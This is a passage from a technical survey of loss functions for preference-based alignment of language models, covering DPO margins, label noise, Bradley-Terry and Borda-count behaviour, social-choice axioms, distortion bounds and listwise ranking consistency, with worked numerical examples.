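A fixed margin penalises a model for giving two near-synonyms similar scores, as if one were a good answer and the other a bad one. Mohri and Zhong argue that this forces the model to invent differences. Their alternative, SA-DPO (Structure-Aware DPO), uses the loss $\Phi(u - \Gamma)$ with a separate margin for each pair,

$$\Gamma(y,y') = \tau\,\Delta(y,y').$$

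Here $\Delta$ is the cosine distance between the two responses' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes to represent each response's meaning. The team set $\tau$ to about 3.4, which made the average margin 0.7, the best fixed margin they had found for SimPO. Responses 0.02 apart then get a margin of 0.07, and responses 0.4 apart get 1.36. *AMaPO* (2025) had already proposed a different adaptive margin for DPO-style training.

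The theorem that accompanies SA-DPO concerns a slightly different loss, which divides each pair's loss by $\Phi(-\Gamma)$. That weighting makes the closer of these two pairs count about 2.2 times as much as the other. SA-DPO itself does not use these weights. The proof still works for it, but the only lower bound on the loss that holds for every misranked pair is $\Phi(0)$, so the guarantee is the same $\ln 2$ inequality as without a margin.

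SA-DPO also gives almost no margin to pairs of similar meaning, although the negative theorem, which the margin is meant to address, depends on pairs that the model can barely separate. A small margin is sensible when readers don't care which of the two responses they get. But embeddings may place "take two tablets" very close to "take ten tablets", and ranking those correctly matters a great deal.

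The experiment with near-synonyms was meant to show the benefit. DPO's loss stopped at 0.17 and SA-DPO's fell to 0.003, which Mohri and Zhong present as convergence against DPO's instability. But DPO's average gap was already positive, at about 1.70. A gap of exactly 1.70 on every pair would give a loss of 0.168, so with a reported loss of 0.1695, DPO can have misranked hardly any pairs. SA-DPO lowered the loss by widening the average gap to 6.32. These gaps correspond to predicted preferences of 85 per cent for DPO and 99.8 per cent for SA-DPO, between texts that mean the same thing. If the danger is a model that invents differences between synonyms, SA-DPO did worse. The test also did not compare SA-DPO with a fixed margin, since plain DPO has no margin.

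The evidence from ordinary preference data is better. The team tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on UltraFeedback, a large dataset of AI-graded responses, and split the test pairs at the median semantic distance. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly, averaged over five runs.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct half | 76.6 | 78.0 | 79.0 |
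| Ambiguous half | 71.6 | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| Hard (the most ambiguous 20 per cent) | 59.0 | 65.0 | 70.0 |

SA-DPO's 11-point lead over DPO on the hard pairs is the most striking result, but it is hard to reconcile with the row above it, where the average for the ambiguous half rose by only 1.8 points. If the hard pairs are a fifth of that half, they alone should raise its average by 2.2 points, so SA-DPO must have done slightly worse than DPO on the remaining ambiguous pairs. If the hard pairs are a fifth of the whole test set, it must have done about 4 points worse on the remaining ambiguous pairs.

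On a second dataset, Argilla's DPO-Mix-7k, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked 79.8 per cent of distinct pairs and 74.6 per cent of ambiguous pairs correctly after SA-DPO, against 77.4 and 72.7 after DPO. SimPO scored between the two. The gains over DPO are consistent, at about two points, but on both datasets they were larger for distinct pairs, whereas a method designed to protect near-synonyms should help most with ambiguous ones.

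The Qwen results also show that margins and order are only loosely connected. The model's score gap exceeded the target margin on 58.0 per cent of test pairs after DPO, 63.0 per cent after SimPO and 72.3 per cent after SA-DPO. Compared with DPO, SA-DPO moved 14 percentage points more pairs past the margin but put only about 2 points more in the right order, so it mostly widened gaps that already had the right sign.

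Responses from the SA-DPO model won 58.5 per cent of comparisons with those from the DPO model, according to PairRM, a small model trained to compare responses. This result does not isolate the benefit of scaling the margin, because DPO has no margin. The ranking comparison with SimPO does not isolate it either, because SimPO's published form also drops the reference model. DPO with a fixed margin of 0.7 would have been the natural control.

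### Models that cannot reach the margin

Suppose the score gap can never exceed some limit $K$, and the margin $\gamma$ is larger than that. Even a model that ranks every pair correctly then pays at least $\Phi(K-\gamma)$ per pair. Dividing by $\Phi(-\gamma)$ gives what Mohri and Zhong call the margin-capacity profile,

$$\rho_\Phi(\gamma, K) = \frac{\Phi(K-\gamma)}{\Phi(-\gamma)},$$

which is a lower limit on the additive term when the labels are perfect. For a hinge loss raised to the power $k$, $\max(0,1-u)^k$, it equals

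$$\rho_k(\gamma,K) = \left(1 - \frac{K}{1+\gamma}\right)^{k},$$

so a higher power gives a smaller term. Mohri and Zhong conclude that the cubic hinge has better guarantees than IPO's squared loss, and the squared loss better ones than DPO's logistic loss, when capacity is limited.

The table tests this for $K = 1$, $\gamma = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. It also includes the exponential loss and the sigmoid loss $\sigma(-u)$, which never exceeds 1. The third column repeats the calculation for the sky pair with unrestricted scores. The last column gives the ratio of the force on a pair that the model ranks against its label by a gap of 1 to the force on a pair that it ranks with its label by the same gap.

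| Loss | Additive term, perfect labels, gap at most 1 | Additive term, 70 to 30 split, any gap | Relative force on a contradicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic hinge | 0.30 | 0.58 | 4.0 |
| Exponential | 0.37 | 0.62 | 7.4 |
| Squared | 0.44 | 0.54 | 2.0 |
| Logistic | 0.62 | 0.49 | 1.3 |
| Hinge | 0.67 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| Sigmoid | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

The hierarchy holds for perfect labels, although Mohri and Zhong's approximation for the logistic loss, $1 - K/\gamma$, gives 0.50 instead of 0.62. With a contested pair, the hierarchy is almost exactly reversed. The plain hinge reaches 0.30, the lowest value possible for any convex loss, and the cubic hinge's value is nearly twice that.

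The profile gives no reason to choose a large margin. With $K$ fixed, $K/(1+\gamma)$ shrinks as the margin $\gamma$ grows, so the profile of every polynomial hinge tends to 1. Mohri and Zhong write that it decays to zero, and contrast this with bounded losses, for which it tends to 1. At a margin of 20, the cubic hinge's profile is already 0.86. The exponential loss has a profile of 0.37 at every margin, which is lower than the cubic hinge's once the margin exceeds about 2.5.

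A larger margin can pay when training stops at the same excess loss $\epsilon$ regardless of the margin. For the logistic loss, Mohri and Zhong derive an approximate optimum of

$$\gamma^* \approx K + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\epsilon}{\beta K}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, a limit of $K = 10$ and an excess loss of 0.1, this gives a margin of 5.4. Minimising the bound numerically gives 6.1. At that margin the bound allows a ranking error of up to 2.0 per cent, compared with 14.4 per cent without a margin. The calculation assumes perfect labels. Reaching the same excess loss also takes much wider gaps with a margin of 6 than with none.

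A smaller profile means a better guarantee but not necessarily a better ranking. In the second column of the table, a model at the limit ranks every pair correctly under all six losses. A heavy penalty can, however, change the order itself. Suppose a reward model scores responses by $a$ times their clarity plus $b$ times their accuracy, with $a^2 + b^2 \le 1$. In 80 per cent of pairs, the winner is one unit clearer and equally accurate. In the other 20 per cent, the winner is half a unit less clear but one unit more accurate. Any model in which $b$ is more than half of $a$ ranks all the pairs correctly.

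With a margin of 2, minimising the hinge loss gives a ratio $b/a$ of 0.29, the logistic loss 0.35 and the squared loss 0.45. All three misrank the smaller group. The cubic hinge gives 0.60 and ranks everything correctly. Its gradient grows with the square of the shortfall, so the pairs furthest below the margin have more influence on how the model uses its limited capacity.

Suppose instead that the labels on the smaller group are wrong. The calculation is the same, so the cubic hinge is the only one of the four losses that learns the mistakes. Scattered errors also do damage. If a pair has a clear winner but 10 per cent of its labels are wrong, then with unrestricted scores and the same margin, the score gap that minimises the loss is 3 for the hinge, 2.4 for the squared loss and 1.5 for the cubic hinge. The squared loss and the cubic hinge therefore leave the pair closer to a tie, where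 a small error elsewhere in the network can reverse the order.

### The capacity experiment and noisy labels

Mohri and Zhong tested the hierarchy on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used a margin of 1 and trained a small set of added weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Final accuracy was 71.6 per cent for DPO, 94.5 for IPO and 99.7 for the cubic hinge. Their appendix does not specify whether accuracy was measured on training or test pairs, so these figures may not show how well each loss generalises to new comparisons.

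They are very probably training pairs. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) used frontier models as arbitrators and found wrong labels in the HH-RLHF test set. Aligned models disagreed with the label on 73 to 83 per cent of those pairs, so a model with 99.7 per cent test accuracy would have to share nearly all the annotators' mistakes. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) suggests that HH-RLHF has more label noise than other preference datasets, and reports that it has many more pairs of similar responses.

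If so, the experiment confirms that heavier penalties fit the given labels more completely, but not that the model ranks new responses well. DPO's lower figure may even be partly desirable. Song and colleagues identified training pairs whose labels contradict those of similar pairs. During DPO training, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked 41 per cent of these as labelled, compared with 71 per cent of clean pairs. At step 100, 56.7 per cent of the contradictory pairs opposed the model's overall update, compared with 37.0 per cent of clean ones. The logistic loss caps each such pair's influence on the update, whereas the cubic hinge lets it grow without limit.

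One response is to repair the data. Song and colleagues corrected or removed the suspect training pairs and retrained with DPO from scratch. Accuracy rose by 0.5 to 0.6 per cent overall, and by 3.1 to 3.5 per cent on test pairs whose labels they had reversed.

Another is to bound the loss. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses for which $\ell(u) + \ell(-u)$ is a constant $C$, such as the sigmoid loss. If noise flips each label with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected loss on a pair becomes

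$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(u) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-u) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(u) + \varepsilon C.$$

For $\varepsilon$ below one half, this is a scaled-down clean loss plus a constant, so the noise does not change which score function is best. The result also holds for noise that depends on which response is better, as when an annotator favours one model's answers. Swapping the two responses also swaps the label, so presenting each pair in random order makes the noise affect both labels equally. Suppose the first response is better in 80 per cent of pairs, and noise flips none of those labels but half of the others. With random ordering, this is equivalent to flipping 10 per cent of all labels.

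Nishimori and colleagues also prove that the tuned policy improves on the reference model if the reward orders all responses correctly, even if the sizes of the rewards are wrong. This supports judging a loss by the order it produces. However, their noise model assumes that flipping rates are the same across pairs, whereas real annotators err more on some comparisons than on others.

A symmetric loss can be convex only if it is a straight line, so every bounded symmetric loss is non-convex and training can get stuck. The sigmoid loss has a gradient of magnitude 0.25 on a tied pair but only 0.007 on a pair that is wrong by 5. This small gradient limits the effect of wrong labels, but it also makes the model slow to correct its own confident mistakes. Adding a margin also breaks the symmetry. With a margin of 2, the sigmoid losses for a pair's two possible labels add up to 1.76 at a tie and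 approach 1 at wide gaps, so the argument about flipped labels no longer applies.

### Abstaining on close pairs

A ranker can leave close pairs unordered instead of adjusting the margin for them, as in the abstention framework of Mao and colleagues. The resulting guarantees weaken as the distance threshold shrinks, about as quickly for the sigmoid loss as for the hinge loss.

Each skipped pair adds a fixed cost $c$ to the loss, so abstaining lowers the loss only if the ranker would have misranked more than a fraction $c$ of the pairs it skips. In the image-ranking experiment, a threshold of 0.7 and a cost of 0.1 lowered the average loss from 8.33 to 8.25 per cent, a change smaller than the variation between runs. At a cost of 0.3, the same threshold raised the loss to 9.73 per cent. With a threshold of 0.9, the ranker skipped about 59 per cent of all pairs (calculated from the reported losses),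 and the loss rose to 8.54 per cent even at the lowest cost.

For preference data, the nearest equivalent would be to drop close pairs from training or to let a reward model output a tie. Either way, the model would not have to separate true synonyms. But a rule based on distance would also tend to discard pairs of answers that differ only in "two tablets" and "ten tablets", so the threshold would have to reflect how much a difference matters to the reader.

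## What the loss learns when no set of scores fits the preferences

Some ranking mistakes remain even with unlimited model capacity, unlimited data and careful annotators, because scores can express only certain patterns of preference. Duchi and colleagues gave a counterexample of this kind, in which people compared some pairs far more often than others. But the logistic loss can produce the wrong order even when people compare every pair equally often. Pukdee and colleagues describe what it learns in such cases.

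### The preferences in the data

For a given prompt $x$, let $n$ be the number of records in which response $y$ beat response $y'$, and $n'$ the number in which it lost to $y'$. The preference distribution of the data is

$$\omega(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{n}{n + n'},$$

which is simply how often $y$ won when the two met. It assumes nothing about scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model can reproduce it exactly if and only if there is a positive function $h$ with

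$$\frac{n}{n'} = \frac{h(x,y)}{h(x,y')}$$

for every pair that the data compare. The scores are then $\log h$. With three responses, this means that the odds have to multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1, or 86 per cent of the time.

One way of collecting data guarantees such a fit. Suppose that, for each prompt, the winner comes from a distribution $p_+$ and the loser from a distribution $p_-$, and that neither draw depends on the other. The scores are then

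$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}.$$

Conversely, whenever a Bradley-Terry model fits, some dataset with independent winners and losers has the same preference distribution, though the real data may have been generated differently.

Developers come close to independent sampling when they take every winner from a strong model and every loser from a weak one. Under the formula, a response that the strong model writes three times as often as the weak one then gets a score of $\ln 3$, whether or not readers would like it. If the weak model is also DPO's reference model and $\beta = 1$, the best policy is $p_- \cdot (p_+/p_-) = p_+$, so perfect training just copies the strong model.

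The winning and losing responses are not independent when someone writes the winner by editing the loser. Pukdee and colleagues give a lack of independence as a warning sign that the Bradley-Terry model may not suit the data, but they concede that independence is hard to test on long texts.

### The closest Bradley-Terry model

When no scores fit, the logistic loss still has a definite target. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant and a scaling factor, it equals

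$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\omega(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big],$$

where the average runs over pairs in proportion to how often the data compare them. Training therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real preferences, and a pair that people compare ten times as often counts ten times as much.

They tested this on 16 artificial items. No set of scores fit the preferences, but they knew the closest Bradley-Terry model. As the data grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the error in the learned scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07, while the error in the predicted preferences fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. On data that scores could fit, the error in the predicted preferences fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points.

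The model that fits the preferences most closely can still rank responses in the wrong order. For example, suppose there are three responses to the prompt "How does a vaccine work?" A explains it through a football match, B is a plain account, and C is the same as B but with a muddled last sentence. The 55 per cent of readers who follow football like A best, and the other 45 per cent like it least. In both groups, 95 per cent prefer B to C.

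| Pair | Actual preference for the first | Preference predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 55% | 39% |
| A and C | 55% | 71% |
| B and C | 95% | 79% |

The order A, B, C agrees with the majority on every pair. But the odds of A beating C are not the product of the odds of A beating B and B beating C, which would have A beating C 96 per cent of the time. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the logistic loss is lowest at scores of about 0.89 for A, 1.33 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first. The resulting order, B, A, C, has a ranking error of 0.35, compared with 0.317 for A, B, C.

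The scores here were unrestricted, so the minimizability gap of about 0.07 nats comes from the preferences alone. With that gap, the square-root form of the $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound allows an excess ranking error of up to 0.37, but the actual excess is 0.033.

The order also depends on how often the developers ask about each pair, even if everyone's preferences stay the same. If annotators compare A with B four times as often as they compare each of the other pairs, A and B tie. If they compare A with B ten times as often, A comes first, and the scores are about 1.16, 1.04 and 0.

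### Counting wins

At the minimum of the logistic loss, the slope with respect to each score is zero. If all pairs are equally common, this gives one equation for each response $a$:

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} P(a \succ c).$$

The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for $a$, and the right side is the number it actually gets. The fit reproduces each response's total wins, regardless of which opponents it beat. Since a higher score means more predicted wins, sorting by score is the same as sorting by total wins. A wins 110 of its 200 comparisons, B wins 140 of its 200, and C wins 50 of its 200.

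Ranking by total wins is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that it gives the same order as the logistic loss when scores are unrestricted and all pairs are equally common. The faults of the Borda count therefore carry over to reward models. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists two that appear in the vaccine example. The rule can fail to rank first a response that beats every other one head to head, as it does with A. It is also sensitive to near-copies. Without C, A would beat B by 55 to 45, but adding C, a slightly worse version of B, moves B into first place. A model that generates its own comparison data often produces such near-copies.

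The rule can overrule a majority's first choice. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red gets 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2, so red comes first although three of the five people like blue best. Those three could make blue win by falsely ranking red last, which would lower red to 4 wins and raise green to 5. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have the same incentive to misreport their preferences.

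### Annotators who want different things

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. In the vaccine example, whether a reader follows football is hidden context. In their analysis, the learned order matches the order of the responses' average value to all users if scores are unrestricted, all pairs are equally common, and users' deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response (with a mild condition on its shape).

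Otherwise the learned ranking may not follow average value, even when the majority preference does. Suppose 60 per cent of users value A at 10 and the rest at 0, 90 per cent value B at 3 and the rest at 1, and everyone values C at 2. A has the highest average, 6 against 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and in Siththaranjan and colleagues' setup it wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others. But B beats C 90 per cent of the time, so if each pair is compared 100 times, B wins 130 comparisons to A's 120 and ranks first.

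No other method could always recover the averages from comparisons. In one population, half the users value response B 3 points above A, and the other half value it 1 point below. In a second population, half value B 1 point above A, and the other half value it 3 points below. The comparisons split evenly in both populations, so any method must rank the two responses the same way in both, even though users value B more on average in the first and A more in the second.

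For the same reason, following the majority is not always right. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. Leaving the grant out benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need it.

Their experiment used the HH-RLHF data, in which half the labels are for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They measured how often a reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. The rate was 52.4 per cent for a model trained on the helpfulness labels, 3.7 per cent for one trained on the harmlessness labels, and 25.1 per cent for one trained on both. The harmlessness model's accuracy at judging helpfulness was 49.5 per cent, about the same as guessing, while the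 combined model's was 68.2 per cent.

Their remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each response instead of one. Judging responses by the low end of the range penalises those that the two kinds of annotator would score very differently. One version cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4 per cent, with a helpfulness accuracy of 66.2. This method makes the scoring more cautious, but it doesn't determine how much weight each group of annotators should have.

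### Unanimous and majority preferences

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, judge reward learning by two requirements from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response ranks higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the model can express an order that agrees with the majority on every pair, training produces that order. The vaccine example violates only the second requirement, because when scores are unrestricted, every pair is compared equally often and each person's preferences form an order, a response that everyone prefers to another always has more wins.

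The first requirement can fail when the score must be a weighted sum of fixed features. In a version of their construction, the features are detail and accuracy. Response X has 2 units of detail and 1 of accuracy, Y has 1 of each, and Z has none of either. Response Z′ has a tiny amount ε less detail than Z and ε/2 more accuracy. For 60 per cent of people, accuracy matters four times as much as detail. The other 40 per cent dislike detail and ignore accuracy.

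Everyone prefers Z′ to Z, the first group because it is more accurate and the second because it is shorter. Among X, Y and Z, the first group prefers more detailed responses and the second prefers less detailed ones, so preferences on each pair split 60 to 40. The logistic loss is lowest when consecutive scores for these three responses are 0.27 apart, which happens with a weight of about 0.27 on detail and none on accuracy. With these weights, Z′ scores below Z. The construction also includes near-copies of X and Y so that X, Y and Z count equally.

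Ge and colleagues prove that linear scores can fail both requirements with the logistic, exponential and hinge losses, and more generally with convex losses that are lower somewhere than they are at a tie. This can happen even when every person gives a complete ranking and all pairs are equally common. The proof assumes fixed features, as when developers train only the last layer of a reward model. A network that also adjusts its features could learn to separate Z′ from Z. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) argues that the linear setting is better suited to a different case, in which the voters are a few written principles rather than many people.

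Counting only the majority's choice on each pair, much as Duchi and colleagues proposed, restores majority consistency. But Ge and colleagues prove that no linear method using only the direction of each majority can always respect unanimous preferences, because such a method treats a unanimous vote the same as a narrow majority.

Their method meets both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that a linear score could place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most other responses by majority vote. The method is efficient to compute, but it needs the majority preference for every pair, and most preference datasets leave most pairs unlabeled and have only one label for each of the rest.

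### The cost in average usefulness

A broken voting rule may or may not harm users much. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the harm by dividing the highest average utility that any policy could give users by the average utility of the policy that training produces. A method's distortion is the largest such ratio over all populations. A distortion of 3 means that users may get as little as a third of the average utility that was possible.

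In their model, each user values each response between 0 and 1 and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(x)-u(y)))$. The constant $\kappa$ says how sharply choices respond to value (they write it as $\beta$, but it has nothing to do with DPO's). If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

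which is about 2.5 for $\kappa = 5$. Suppose that a fifth of users value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. A's average is 0.20 and that of every other response is 0.08. But the fifth who love A choose it almost always, and the rest still choose it 38 per cent of the time, so A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. No amount of such data would reveal that A is 2.5 times as good as the others.

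If there is no limit on how far the policy can move from the reference model, RLHF (the reward model followed by reinforcement learning) puts all its probability on the Borda winner. Its distortion is then at most $D^2$, or 6.4 for $\kappa = 5$. For large $\kappa$, it is at least about $\kappa$, twice the unavoidable amount. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis.

The results are much worse when the policy has to stay close to the reference model. The distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with $\kappa$, and it is unbounded for some ways of choosing which responses to compare. In the exponential case, nearly all the comparisons involve a response that the policy can hardly ever write. The policy has to choose between two other responses, which are ranked by how each did against that one. Those comparisons overstate the value of a response that a tiny minority loves.

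*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) is more reassuring. It finds that RLHF can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible model if the training responses come from the same distribution as the reference model's outputs, and that a mismatch reduces this usefulness only moderately unless it is extreme. This cannot hold for every population if the policy may drift without limit, because no method can do well on the even split described above. The finding still suggests collecting comparisons on responses that the model being tuned would write, as a practical precaution.

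### When the right order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, defend reward models on different grounds. They argue that a reward model used to pick the best response only has to put responses in the right order, so the Bradley-Terry probabilities need not be correct. They assume that each response has a fixed true utility and that annotators choose the better of two responses at least half the time, and more often when the gap in utility is wider.

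The vaccine example violates this assumption. If A were truly better than B and B better than C, the gap between A and C would be the widest, and A would beat C at least 95 per cent of the time.

The logistic loss does give the right order when the assumption holds, people compare all pairs equally often, and the scores are unrestricted. A better response then wins more often against every opponent, so it has more wins in total and gets a higher score. If people compare some pairs more often than others, the order can be wrong. Suppose responses P, Q, R and S run from best to worst, and the better of any two wins about 75 per cent of the time, almost regardless of how far apart they are in quality. If the data include only comparisons of Q with R, R with S, and P with S, the fitted scores put R and P each 1.1 above S, and Q 2.2 above S. These scores order all three compared pairs correctly,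 but they rank Q above P.

Sun and colleagues also prove that a model that agrees with the labels will mostly agree with the true order. But their bound for all pairs together requires the model to match more than 85 per cent of labels, and annotators to be right more than 90 per cent of the time on nearly every pair. If preferences split 84 to 16, as the InstructGPT agreement rate would imply, neither condition holds.

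Their alternative to the Bradley-Terry model is an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won. This is easier to train, but it still ranks responses by their Borda count. A perfect classifier would give B a 70 per cent chance of having won, A 55 per cent and C 25 per cent.

Ranking responses in the right order is also not quite enough for reinforcement learning. According to *The Sign Estimator* (2025), two reward functions that rank responses in the same order lead to the same best policies without a KL penalty, but generally not with one. With a penalty of any size, scores of 10, 1 and 0 make the policy favour the first response over the second far more than the second over the third, while scores of 2, 1 and 0 make it favour each over the next equally.

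### One label per pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice if it breaks the rules of voting theory. According to the summary in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), their answer is that RLHF follows the majority when a single evaluator labels each comparison.

This happens because a single label for a pair can't show disagreement. If the labels contain no cycle, some order satisfies all of them, and the logistic loss leads to such an order, as in Mohri and Zhong's theorem for data without noise. But that order then reflects only one reader's choice on each pair. If one random reader labels each pair in the vaccine example, the three labels match the order A, B, C only 29 per cent of the time. They form a cycle 25 per cent of the time and a different order 46 per cent of the time. A network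 that learns from many similar prompts will also pool their labels, which brings back the disagreement that single labels hide.

### Preferences that go in circles

Majority preferences can form a cycle even if each person's preferences form an order. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, and every ranking contradicts the majority on at least one pair in the cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if no response beats all the others, there must be a cycle.

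Cycles become almost certain in random models of preference as the number of responses grows. If a large group of people rank three responses at random, the chance of a cycle in the majority preference is about 9 per cent. Three hundred responses can be split into a hundred separate groups of three, and the chance that none of these has a cycle is about 1 in 10,000. Real preferences are far from random, so this calculation overstates the problem. A cycle among poor responses also does little harm if one good response beats them all.

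Nash learning from human feedback drops scores. It treats choosing a response as a game in which two players each pick a response, and the one people prefer wins by the margin of that preference. The tuned policy is an equilibrium, a mix of responses that no opponent can beat on average. Suppose X beats Y 70 to 30, Y beats Z 60 to 40 and Z beats X 55 to 45. The equilibrium policy writes X 29 per cent of the time, Y 14 per cent and Z 57 per cent. The logistic loss would rank X first, because its large win over Y outweighs its narrow defeat by Z. Without a KL limit, the equilibrium is known in voting theory as a maximal lottery.

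Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has a distortion of exactly $D$, the lowest possible, even when the policy has to stay near the reference model and whichever pairs the data favour. They first bound the average win rate of any response by the average utilities $\bar u$:

$$P(x \succ y) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \kappa\Big(\tfrac14\,\bar u(x) - \ell\,\bar u(y)\Big), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\kappa)-\tfrac12}{\kappa}.$$

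The same bound holds for averages over two policies. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one best for users. With those two policies in place of $x$ and $y$, the left side is at least zero, so the best policy's average utility is at most $1/(4\ell) = D$ times that of the equilibrium policy.

The method needs an estimate of how people would judge any two responses, which a single score per response cannot provide. It also lets a narrow majority decide the outcome. In the vaccine example, A beats both of its rivals, so without a KL limit the equilibrium policy always writes A, and 45 per cent of readers always get the response they like least.

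## Losses and quality measures for ranked lists

The ranking error counts a swap between the first two of eight responses the same as a swap between the last two. Search engineers usually care more about the top of the list, and several alignment methods have adopted their measures, which give the top more weight. When people disagree about the responses, the best order depends on the measure, so a loss can be consistent with one measure but not another.

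### The best order for each measure

The formulas for DCG and its normalised form, NDCG, are

$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_i \frac{G_i}{\log_2(1+\tau_i)}, \qquad \mathrm{NDCG} = \frac{\mathrm{DCG}}{\max \mathrm{DCG}},$$

where $G_i$ is the gain of response $i$, $\tau_i$ is its position, and the maximum is over all orders of the list. The first three positions have weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.50.

Suppose people ask a chatbot why their laptop is slow. Response A offers general advice and has a gain of 0.3 for every user. Response B explains how to repair one fault, and has a gain of 1 for the 40 per cent of users whose laptops have that fault and 0 for everyone else.

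| Criterion | A | B | Best first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users who prefer it | 60% | 40% | A |
| Average gain (DCG) | 0.30 | 0.40 | B |
| Average normalised gain (NDCG) | 0.70 | 0.34 | A |

For users without the fault, the best possible DCG is 0.3, so A's gain becomes 1 after normalisation. For users with the fault, the best possible DCG is 1.19, so the gains become 0.25 for A and 0.84 for B. NDCG gives every user's best list the same value, however little that list helps them. The pairwise logistic loss puts A first because the majority prefers it, so it isn't consistent with DCG.

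### Consistency of the list losses

*Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2008) introduced ListMLE and proved it consistent for an error measure that is 0 if the predicted order matches the observed order exactly and 1 otherwise. The best prediction under this measure is the order that people give most often. The proof assumes that if $i$ comes just before $j$ in the most common order, then every order with $i$ ahead of $j$ is more common than the same order with the two swapped. Plackett-Luce distributions with distinct scores satisfy this assumption. The theorem also covers ListNet's cross-entropy and a loss based on cosine similarity, so it can't explain why ListMLE beat both in the paper's experiments.

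Without the assumption, ListMLE can miss its target, the most common order. Suppose 40 per cent of people rank three responses X, Y, Z, another 35 per cent rank them Y, Z, X, and 25 per cent rank them Z, Y, X. The loss is lowest at scores of about 0 for X, 1.06 for Y and 0.34 for Z, which give the order Y, Z, X. It's hard to call this a failure, because 60 per cent of people put X last and the order Y, Z, X agrees with the majority on every pair. The target itself is questionable, since it also treats one swap at the bottom of a list as no better than a complete reversal. Xia, Liu and Li, in *Statistical Consistency of Top-k Ranking*, later based the target on the top $k$ positions and showed how to modify existing losses to be consistent with it. The modified losses worked significantly better in their experiments.

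For DCG, ordinary regression is enough. Cossock and Zhang, in *Statistical Analysis of Bayes Optimal Subset Ranking*, show that sorting by average gain gives the highest expected DCG. Swapping two items changes the expected DCG by the difference in their position weights times the difference in their average gains, so moving the better item up never hurts. They also prove that accurate predictions of the gains limit the loss of DCG. In a simple version of such a bound, with position weights $c_k$, average gains $g_j$ and predictions $\hat g_j$,

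$$\text{lost DCG} \;\le\; \sqrt{2\textstyle\sum_k c_k^2}\;\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j (\hat g_j - g_j)^2}.$$

For eight responses the first factor is 2.15, so if every prediction is within 0.05 of the truth, the list loses at most about 0.30. Yahoo used similar methods in its search engine. But this kind of regression had the lowest win rates in the LiPO experiments.

The best order under NDCG sorts items by their average normalised gain. In *On NDCG Consistency of Listwise Ranking Methods*, Ravikumar, Tewari and Yang (2011) found that several common listwise losses are inconsistent with NDCG and showed how to correct them. They report that the corrected losses ranked real data better.

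In the laptop example, changing the normaliser can put the worse option first. If the fault affects 64 per cent of users instead of 40, B is better by all three criteria, though its average normalised gain is only 0.54 to A's 0.52. A softmax cross-entropy with the gains as labels divides each user's gains by their sum instead of by the best DCG. The averages are then 0.51 for A and 0.49 for B, so minimising the loss puts A first. In *An Alternative Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank*, Bruch (2019) proposed a different cross-entropy that is a convex bound on NDCG and is consistent with it in settings common in search.

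### What the lambda loss guarantees

The lambda loss weights each pair by $\Delta_{ij}$, the change in DCG from swapping the two responses. If the labels are certain, a low loss guarantees a good list:

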